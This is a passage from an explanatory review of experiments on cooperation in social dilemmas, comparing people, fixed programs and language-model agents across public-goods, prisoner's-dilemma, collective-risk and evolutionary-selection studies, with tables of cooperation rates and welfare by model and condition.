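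People earned substantially more than every program except the imitator. Against the best-reply program, many learned within 40 rounds to produce a large amount and wait for the program to cut back, as a firm with a binding commitment would. Some found even more profitable methods. Planning for the program's reactions didn't lead to cooperation, though. When the person leads and the program follows, their combined profit is 16% lower than in equilibrium. A person who tried to cooperate by making 27 units would have done worse, because the program's best reply is to make about 40.

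The imitator was hard to exploit because it didn't cut production when its opponent expanded. As long as the price is above the cost of production, the firm that makes more earns more, so if a person expanded to 54 units, the imitator would make 54 in the next round. It would not have followed a person who cut back, since the firm making less earns less. The imitator earned more than its human opponents on average, but both sides had very low profits or even losses.

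Dürsch and colleagues also compared these results with a similar experiment in which people played each other. People were much less aggressive towards human opponents than towards computers. Someone who can work out how to exploit another person may therefore choose not to, and people's behaviour towards a learning program is a poor guide to how they treat each other.

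## Language-model agents in mixed groups

A language model is a computer program, like the opponents in that experiment, but it learned from human-written text, including decades of research on the prisoner's dilemma. When it cooperates in a group, it may have inferred that cooperation would bring it a higher payoff, or it may be copying the other members. Its training or the wording of its instructions may also have made cooperation its default.

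These explanations lead to different predictions. A strategic agent should behave differently when the payoffs change. An imitator should copy its partners even when doing so doesn't improve its payoff. A habit should persist when either the payoffs or the partners' behavior changes, though rewording the instructions may break it.

### Does reasoning lead to free-riding?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Early results suggested that this makes them less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a one-shot game in groups of four. Each player either kept 100 points or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and split evenly. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but everyone ends up with 200 if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. Each model made the decision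 100 times:

| Model family | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off or on) | 99 | 93 |

Only the Claude figures compare the same model with reasoning off and on, and they show the smallest drop. The models in the other pairs may also differ in training. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a series of steps before deciding, and its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. This test used the same model throughout, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. In one trial, the steps included ensuring self-interest, a goal that was not in the original instructions.

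In a one-shot game, an agent that cares only about its own points should defect, so these results don't show that reasoning models misunderstand cooperation. Repeated games are a better test. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one without this option, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool. Each pool grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally.

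| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others, but o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more. At the highest reasoning setting, it still earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed, probably because the agents spent so much on punishing each other.

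Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the pattern has changed. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous programs and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Their overall cooperation rates ranged from 52% to 57%, compared with 43% to 57% for three older models without reasoning.

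The researchers also changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice whatever the partner did. The newer models then cooperated every time, but the older ones only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' explanations mentioned matching the partner's choice, which suggests they were copying the partner without checking whether this raised their own payoff.

The comparison has weaknesses because the two generations differ in size and training, and because de Melo and colleagues asked only the newer models to explain every decision in the main runs. When cooperation was always best, newer models with less time to reason still did better than the older ones, so part of the improvement probably comes from training. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that modern models mostly defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Better reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make models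 uncooperative in general, but it may make them more selective about when they cooperate.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning models together

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible proportion, for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups gained 740. These figures seem to be the whole group's gain compared with keeping all its points, which can be at most 4,000.

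In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. Its lead within groups is not evidence of clever play, since an unconditional defector would have led by even more.

The two models also became more alike. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o contributed 95% of the time at first and o1 20%. Over the game, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 more, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. If o1 had sought only its own immediate payoff, the others' contributions would have given it no reason to contribute more. Imitation is a natural explanation for both changes, and Li and Shirado compare o1's to people joining a bandwagon. But o1 may also have been trying to keep the others contributing, which the experiment can't rule out.

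### How one sentence changes a strategy

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found that small changes in wording can matter more than the payoffs. They called the two moves L and R, and asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. With neutral instructions and the usual payoffs, all five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation.

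The researchers then added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points." Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o became almost unconditional defectors, although the instructions had already defined their reward as their total points. This made them worse at maximizing their points. GPT-4o's usual strategy, for example, never forgives a defection, so a constant defector playing against it soon has fewer points than a cooperator would.

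Telling a model to be "selfish" or "rational" doesn't give it a particular decision procedure. The model may defect every time, which requires no prediction or planning. An experiment that compares "rational" agents with "cooperative" ones may only be comparing two sets of instructions.

Last-round behavior also seems to differ between developers. In a game that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated throughout. De Melo and colleagues found the same difference between later models from the two companies. Against generous programs, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Concern for its own score can't explain Claude's cooperation in a known last round.

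### Paying a fair share when there is no risk

The clearest attempt to separate habit from strategy is *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which varies both the payoffs and the partners in a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, there is a probability p that everyone loses whatever they have kept.

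If every player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to prevent. The researchers then reworded the instructions neutrally and told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The average contributions per player were:

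| | No risk, original instructions | No risk, payoff goal stated | 10% risk, payoff goal stated | 90% risk, payoff goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | *0* | *0* | *0* | *20* |

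Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low amount at low risk to the fair share at high risk. Strong dislike of risk could explain why Claude and Gemini paid 20 units at a risk of 10%, but not why they paid when there was no risk. When the researchers asked separately which of two plans would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, yet Claude's and Gemini's contributions in the game hardly changed with the risk.

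The study's title overstates how little the models adapted to others. When partners always contributed a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4), the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while risk explained at most 5%. But the models didn't respond as a payoff-maximiser would. Every model contributed something even when its five partners never contributed, which put the target out of reach. Qwen and Grok each contributed more than 11 units after the target had become impossible to reach.

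Habits that work among copies of the same model can fail in mixed groups. Six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 of their games at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30. Gemini almost always contributes exactly 2 per round. Qwen usually does the same until the last round, when it contributes nothing and the pool ends at 118, just short of the target.

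Skipping the last payment, which looks like free-riding, lowers Qwen's own expected payoff too. It leaves Qwen with 22 units instead of 20, but Qwen keeps them only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of loss. Skipping therefore raises its expected payoff only if 22(1 − p) is more than 20, which means p must be below 1/11, or about 9%. Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so this seems to be a habit tied to the round number.

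Agents that give too much can protect a group from such a partner. A single Grok agent, which contributes nearly everything it has, was enough for five Qwen agents to reach the target in most games. The other models earned more than Grok in these groups, and some contributed less as the number of Grok agents rose.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens if agents copy higher earners. In a population of six agents that all play together, Qwen did best in the long run because the agent that contributes least in a group earns most. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk.

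### One defector among four cooperators

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked, among other questions, whether a cooperative majority can keep a defector cooperating. In each of 20 rounds, five agents received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60% before they split it equally, so a contributor got back 0.32 of each token. The researchers counted any contribution as cooperation, whether it was one token or all 20.

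When five copies of Qwen Plus played without communicating, they never contributed. A group of one Qwen agent and four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no manager to punish anyone, cooperated 99.5% of the time. Even if that figure covers all five agents and every failure was Qwen's, Qwen would still have contributed in 97.5% of rounds.

But the mixed group could exchange messages, so the fairer comparison is with Qwen agents who could talk to each other, and who cooperated 62% of the time. The four Claude agents still seem to have made a large difference, but the experiment doesn't show how. If they would have kept contributing regardless of what Qwen did, then Qwen lost 0.68 tokens for every token it gave, and it most likely contributed because it imitated them or agreed with their messages. If they would have stopped when Qwen didn't contribute, contributing could have been in Qwen's interest.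 Replacing the Claude agents with programs that always contribute would help to distinguish these cases.

The researchers also tested groups of five different models, each leaving out one of six. With an elected manager who could punish, all six groups cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without a manager, cooperation stayed high in the group that left out Qwen but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in each of the others. Grok 3 also defected when playing with copies of itself, and in groups that included both Grok 3 and Qwen, the two models' contributions drifted towards zero by the last round.

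Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain one defector but not two, but their results don't fit that rule neatly. The combination without Grok had only one model that mostly defected when playing with copies of itself, and cooperation in that combination still fell by at least 9 points. Which models make up the majority may matter as much as the number of defectors. The measurements are also noisy. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although neither experiment had a manager or any communication.

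The effect of punishment is simpler to explain. Keeping all 20 tokens gains a player 13.6, but a manager who spends the full punishment budget of 10 on that player takes away 30. Cooperation in groups of Grok agents rose from 16% to 100% once they had a manager. A strategic agent would respond this way, but so would one that had learned to obey authority.

### Persistent defectors in a larger population

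In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents, instructed to keep defecting, in a population of 104. Agents had six network neighbours on average and played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each. With GPT-5.5, the overall cooperation rate was 0.830, compared with 0.954 without the defectors. With GLM-4.7, it was 0.654, compared with 0.779.

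These rates include the defectors' own moves. If the other 99 agents had behaved exactly as before, GPT-5.5's rate would still have dropped to about 0.908. The ordinary agents' own rate can be estimated by removing the defectors' moves:

| | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone, no persistent defectors** | 95.4% | 77.9% |
| **Everyone, with five defectors** | 83.0% | 65.4% |
| **Ordinary agents only, with five defectors** | 87.2% | 68.7% |
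| **Ordinary agents with each other, if they never cooperated with a defector** | 91.6% | 72.2% |

The last row assumes that the defectors had an average number of neighbours. Even if the ordinary agents defected against them in every round, cooperation among the ordinary agents must have fallen by about 4 to 6 points. If the ordinary agents sometimes cooperated with the defectors, it fell by more.

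Each agent knew whom it was playing and could see their last three rounds together, so a careful reciprocator wouldn't need to treat its other neighbours differently after a bad experience with one. The instructions may have encouraged distrust to spread. After each round, an agent summed up all its games in at most two sentences, focusing on whether cooperation or defection felt safer. Bad experiences with one neighbour could easily affect this summary, which the agent then used when playing all the others.

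The defectors illustrate the problem with prompted roles. Their instructions describe them as self-interested, but in Chen and colleagues' examples they defected in all 25 rounds. Against a tit-for-tat neighbour, that earns only about half as much as defecting in the last round alone.

### Prompted cooperators

Resilient cooperators stabilized cooperation in the human population that Mao and colleagues studied, and Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether such cooperators have the same effect among language models. In groups of five copies of a small model, every pair played ten rounds of the usual prisoner's dilemma and repeated this over many episodes without learning who their partners were. In some groups, two of the five were instructed to be forgiving, long-term cooperators. The researchers call the other three "rational players", but they had no added role.

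| Model | Type | Change in the other agents' cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | Reasoning | +14.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | Reasoning | +11.8 |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** | Reasoning | +0.9 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | Ordinary | −8.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Ordinary | −11.5 |

The prompted cooperators helped in two of the five models and hurt in two. Half of an ordinary agent's partners in these groups were prompted cooperators, so the increases may have come entirely from games with them. The published averages don't show whether the ordinary agents also cooperated more with each other.

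The cooperators in this test were also more lenient than those in Mao and colleagues' experiment, who stopped cooperating for the rest of a game after a defection. Their instructions suggest answering a defection with a single round of defection and then trying to cooperate again. A partner who always defects against that rule gets 5 and 1 alternately, or 30 points in ten rounds, the same as it would get by always cooperating. A payoff-maximiser therefore has little reason to cooperate, so the improvement in Qwen and DeepSeek probably comes more from imitation or a habit of reciprocating than from calculation.

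Qwen's written reasoning supports this to some extent. In games against fixed programs, Qwen often made the same one-round calculation as a myopic best-responder and concluded that it should defect. Written reasoning doesn't always accurately show how a model reached its answer, but here changing the instructions had the effect one would expect if it did.

Jung and colleagues reminded the models that maximising the immediate payoff may not give the highest total. Qwen cooperated more with generous programs than with extortionate ones, by 53 percentage points before the reminder and 80 after it. It also cooperated more in the mixed groups after the reminder. The reminder did not help Llama, which already tended to cooperate more with extortionate programs than with generous ones. Llama's lower cooperation in groups with resilient cooperators is therefore hard to interpret as deliberate exploitation.

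### Random agents on a lattice

Some people may play without any stable strategy. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) examined whether adding random agents makes a population of language models more like a human one. They placed 625 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours, and copied the rules of an earlier experiment with people. For each neighbour, a player gets 7 if both cooperate, 10 if it alone defects, and 0 otherwise.

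Of nine models, Llama 4 came closest to the average human cooperation rate. On the lattice, its agents cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Individual cooperation rates varied far more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for Llama 4.

The researchers then replaced 20% of the agents with ones that chose at random. They picked this share after trying several, because higher shares distorted the results more. On the lattice, the correlation between the agents' round-to-round changes in cooperation and those in the human data then rose from 0.28 to 0.47.

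This doesn't show that random agents encourage others to cooperate. A random agent cooperates half the time, so even if the remaining agents didn't change, the average would still rise from 29% to about 33%, and the standard deviation from 7 points to more than 10. A population can therefore look more human even if none of its members respond to their neighbours as people do.

Llama 4's agents responded differently. After defecting on the lattice, they were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, whether or not random agents were present. Simple imitation would have the opposite effect. The agents may instead have repeated whatever earned many points, much like win-stay-lose-shift. A defector earns 10 points from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from the others, so an agent following this rule would keep defecting among cooperators and try something else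 among defectors.

Training also affects how often the models cooperate. The researchers tested two Llama models alongside versions whose alignment training others had partly undone, and the altered versions cooperated at different rates from the originals under the same rules and payoffs.

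## Language-model populations when successful agents spread

A population of language models can become more or less cooperative even if no model changes, because users may switch to a model or an instruction that has worked better for someone else. Two studies from 2026 simulated this switching and got opposite results. In one, cooperation nearly disappeared from large groups as users copied each other. In the other, selection raised cooperation almost to its maximum, provided something supported it, such as repeated play or binding contracts.

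### Five hundred users copying each other

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for games of 20 rounds. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the instructions asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, with several synonyms for each. The model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program. There were three games:

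- In the public-good game, each player keeps 1 point or contributes it. The contributions double, and everyone shares them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, each player again keeps or gives up 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes.
- In the shared-resource game, each player harvests a common stock lightly or heavily. If everyone harvests lightly, the stock grows back completely. If everyone harvests heavily, it is gone for good, and each player ends up with 4 points instead of a possible 42.

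The programs could see how many others had cooperated in each past round, but not which ones. They could not communicate or make agreements.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. In every generation, the users' programs played four games in random groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user, picked at random, and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. After 2,000 generations, the averages over 100 runs were:

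| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public good** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| **Shared resource** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest. In the collective-risk game, the total is lowest when the group falls one contributor short of the target, which is worse than nobody contributing. If all 64 players defected, welfare would be 24%, so a score of 23% means the groups almost never reached the target.

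### Why large groups did worse

Willis and colleagues also measured welfare at different fixed shares of selfish and collective strategies. In the public-good game, welfare among Claude's and GPT's strategies collapsed once about 60% of them were selfish. Groups with a selfish GPT majority earned close to the minimum. One typical selfish GPT program defects at first and cooperates only after at least half the others have cooperated in two successive rounds, so a group of such programs never starts cooperating. Gemini's selfish programs were more likely to cooperate at first, and groups made up entirely of them still did well.

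In the collective-risk game, welfare was highest when about half the strategies were collective, because contributions beyond the target are wasted. As the selfish share rose past that point, welfare fell faster in larger groups. In the shared-resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture of four players, but in groups of 64 even the all-collective mixture reached only about 50%.

Selection did not favour the model that coped best with selfishness. In the public-good game with groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with selfish GPT strategies and 16% with selfish Gemini ones. Members who contribute less earn more than others in the same group.

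Willis and colleagues suggest that groups of four did better because some small groups consist entirely of collective agents by chance and outperform the rest. But when groups form at random, a selfish agent is just as likely to land among three cooperators. The collective agent can still gain an advantage from how those three respond to it. Suppose they cooperate in the first round, and afterwards only if everyone else cooperated in the previous round. Over 20 rounds of the public-good game, a fourth player earns 40 points by always cooperating. By always defecting, it earns 21.5 points, with 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19.

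In a group of 64, a rule this strict would let a single defector end cooperation for everyone. If the others instead keep cooperating as long as half the group does, a lone defector earns about 59 points and a cooperator about 40. Players who see only a total can't retaliate against the defector specifically. This explanation also fits a check in which Willis and colleagues had each user play 16 games per generation instead of four. The extra games even out luck in grouping, but they barely changed the results.

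Larger groups also directly strengthened the incentive to defect. A contributor to the public good gets back half a point in a group of four but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. One heavy harvester among light ones lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four and by less than 1% in a group of 64. The experiment can't separate this effect from the difficulty of retaliating in larger groups. Raising the multiplier with group size would help separate the two.

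### Four supports for cooperation

*CoopEval* tested six models on four dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The dilemmas were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a Travelers' Dilemma in which players chose numbers from 2 to 5, and a trust game. The models played each dilemma once in its basic form, and then with different supports for cooperation.

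The prisoner's dilemma shows how each support works. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Defecting on a cooperator gains 1 point immediately but can lose 1 point in every later round, of which there are four on average.
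- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round and see each partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps to distinguish exploiting a cooperator from retaliating against a defector.
- **Mediators.** Players may hand their move to a third party whose rule they all know. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. The mediator makes cooperation conditional, much as programs that read each other do.
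- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay its victim 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the victim with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied to that game. A contract also had to be accepted by every player, and was then binding.

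On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the averages were:

| Support | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Travelers' Dilemma | Trust game | All four games | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
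| **Reputation, fuller version** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| **Mediators** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, which changed the shares but not the models themselves.

GPT-4o shows why selection worked in both directions. In the evenly mixed population, it had the lowest average payoff without support, and also with repetition, mediators and contracts. Without support, it cooperated about half the time in most of the games and the other models exploited it, so selection removed it for cooperating too much. With mediators, it often didn't delegate, so selection removed it for cooperating too little. In some cases its reasoning identified the best action, but it still chose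 at random to remain unpredictable.

The two studies therefore agree where their conditions are similar. Copying successful agents spreads defection when defection has the higher payoff, as it did in the large anonymous groups and in the unsupported dilemmas, and spreads cooperation when a support gives cooperation the higher payoff.

### A winner that lost its partners

A model's score in a mixed population can be a poor predictor of its later performance. In one simulation of the public-good game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common. As the models' shares of the population changed, its payoff fell to second-lowest, and it was eventually outcompeted, along with GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Gemini. Qwen's early success must therefore have depended on partners that became rarer.

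Averaged over the repeats, Qwen started in first place and fell only to third. It initially averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone contributes, so some of its payoff came at the others' expense. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that usually went away as GPT-4o and Qwen became rarer.

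### Why reputation did poorly

*CoopEval* includes a proof that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation among selfish players. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each of them, so the proof doesn't guarantee cooperation. In practice, reputation was far less effective than the other three.

The models cooperated most with partners who had no record yet. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

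Additional information made outcomes worse, although in theory it should improve them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation also tended to be higher when the models saw fewer past rounds and when another round was less likely. The second result is the opposite of what incentives predict, because a good record is worth less when the game is likely to end soon. The models may have had trouble using long histories.

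The models could use records in a stag hunt, where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. They averaged 4.96 out of 5 points with reputation and 3.67 without any support. Across the dilemmas, results ranged from 0.67 in the trust game to 0.04 in the Travelers' Dilemma, where many models undercut their partners from the first round.

The researchers could not simulate selection with reputation because partners changed every round. The replicator dynamics used to model selection require a payoff for each combination of models, but a model's payoff also depended on its partners' earlier experiences with others. It is therefore unknown whether selection would have raised cooperation from this low starting point or eliminated it.

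### Aggressive strategies in pairs

Before studying large groups, Willis, Du and colleagues tried a similar method on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). They had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. They prompted the models in three ways: directly, with an added step in which the model criticised and rewrote its strategy, or with the game disguised as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation.

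Populations of 12 agents then played 1,000-round matches in pairs. Agents reproduced and replaced each other one at a time, as in the model of Nowak and colleagues, until one attitude remained. If attitude made no difference, the probability that aggressive agents would take over would be about equal to their initial share of the population, which was either a third or two thirds.

Two later studies repeated the experiment with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, all from Chinese companies. The table gives the share of runs in which aggression took over, as a range across models and prompts. In the conditions with mistakes, 10% of moves flipped at random.

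| Models | A third aggressive | A third aggressive, with mistakes | Two thirds aggressive | Two thirds aggressive, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two models from the 2025 study** | 4–19% | 15–37% | 35–66% | 41–63% |
| **Four newer US models** | 2–27% | 14–40% | 12–65% | 52–77% |
| **Four Chinese models** | 1–23% | 25–44% | 17–70% | 55–80% |
| *Expected if attitude made no difference* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |

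When populations started out balanced and agents made no mistakes, aggressive strategies did worse than chance for every model and prompt. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat, and in long matches they earned nearly 3 points per round from each other.

The 66% in the first row came from ChatGPT-4o with the direct prompt, and its payoffs explain why aggression did about as well there as chance would predict. Aggressive strategies earned 1.81 per round against each other and a little over 2 against the rest, while cooperative ones earned 1.55 against aggressive opponents. When eight of the 12 agents are aggressive, an agent's per-round averages from its 11 matches add up to about 21.4 points, whichever of the three attitudes it has. With more than four non-aggressive agents, the non-aggressive ones would have scored higher than the aggressive ones.

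Mistakes helped aggressive agents in most cases. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because other agents cannot tell an accidental defection from an attempt at exploitation, so they have less reason to retaliate against either.

They also warn that self-criticism makes aggressive strategies more viable. After ChatGPT-4o critiqued and revised its aggressive strategies, their earnings against cooperative ones rose from 2.09 to 2.57 per round. But the revised strategies earned more because they cooperated more, and their cooperative partners' earnings rose even further, from 1.55 to 2.53. A population using these revised strategies would therefore do less damage than the label "aggressive" suggests.

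### Companies, countries and code

The two extensions found clear differences between models, but no clear pattern by company or country. With the direct prompt and a balanced start, aggression took over in 14% of runs for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for its Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the Chinese models, the figure was 1% for Qwen, 2% for Kimi, 8% for GLM and 9% for DeepSeek. The US and Chinese groups both averaged about 5%.

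In the study of US models, each model turned its own strategies into code, or another model from the same company did, so differences in programming could be mistaken for differences in attitude. To avoid this, Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code for the Chinese models. When DeepSeek V4 rewrote about a tenth of the programs, the share of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 percentage points.

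The number of cases in which cooperative strategies won most often was a less reliable measure. It was six of the 12 combinations of Chinese model and prompt, but nine after the partial rewrite. For the US models, it was ten of 12 in one paper and nine in the other. This number is a poor measure of how much agents cooperate, because neutral strategies won most often in all the other cases, and neutral and cooperative strategies usually behaved almost identically. The frequency of aggressive takeovers is more informative.

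Both these experiments and the study of large groups tested GPT-5.4 Mini. In balanced populations playing in pairs, its aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 12% of runs without mistakes. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies spread to 65% of users in the public-good game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether the copying rule or population size explains this contrast, but the size of the group that plays together seems a better explanation. When Willis and colleagues reduced group size from 64 to four, with the same 512 users and the same copying rule, welfare in the public-good game rose from 4% to 65%. In a pair, each player also knows exactly who defected.

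### How much depends on the copying rule

All these simulations assume that payoffs drive people's choices. In the study of 512 users, nobody stayed with a familiar brand or had to pay to switch. Users copied a randomly chosen peer half the time when the two had earned the same, and only slightly more often when the peer had earned more. Willis and colleagues repeated the simulation with weaker and stronger responses to payoffs. The first column below shows how often a user copied a peer whose payoff was higher by a tenth of the possible range. The other columns show welfare in groups of four and then in groups of 64.

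| Chance of copying | Public good | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **51%** | 71%, 19% | 67%, 26% | 83%, 24% |
| **52%** (main results) | 65%, 4% | 57%, 23% | 91%, 15% |
| **60%** | 49%, 1% | 56%, 24% | 94%, 8% |

Large groups did badly under all three rules. In small groups sharing a resource, the rule with the strongest response to payoffs produced the highest welfare, even though it left only 12% of users with collective instructions. Another 87% had Gemini with selfish instructions, and those strategies preserved the resource well in groups of four. The number of users who ask for a selfish strategy is therefore a poor measure of how selfishly their agents will act.

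The models in this study worked at low reasoning effort, which kept down the cost of writing more than 9,000 strategies. More effort might have produced better ones, although *CoopEval* found little difference between Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. *CoopEval* covers many conditions but has only three repeats of each combination of models, and some of its individual figures are very uncertain. Claude's 0.85 points with contracts has a reported margin of 0.62 either way. The averages over many combinations are more reliable.

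The games were also simple, with known payoffs and usually only two actions. Agreements in *CoopEval* involved at most three players, so its results don't show that contracts would restore cooperation in a group of 64. If each player independently accepts a good contract 98% of the time, three players will all accept it 94% of the time, but 64 players will all accept it only 27% of the time. A mediator could avoid needing unanimity by cooperating whenever most players delegate to it, but a player who didn't delegate could then free-ride on the rest.
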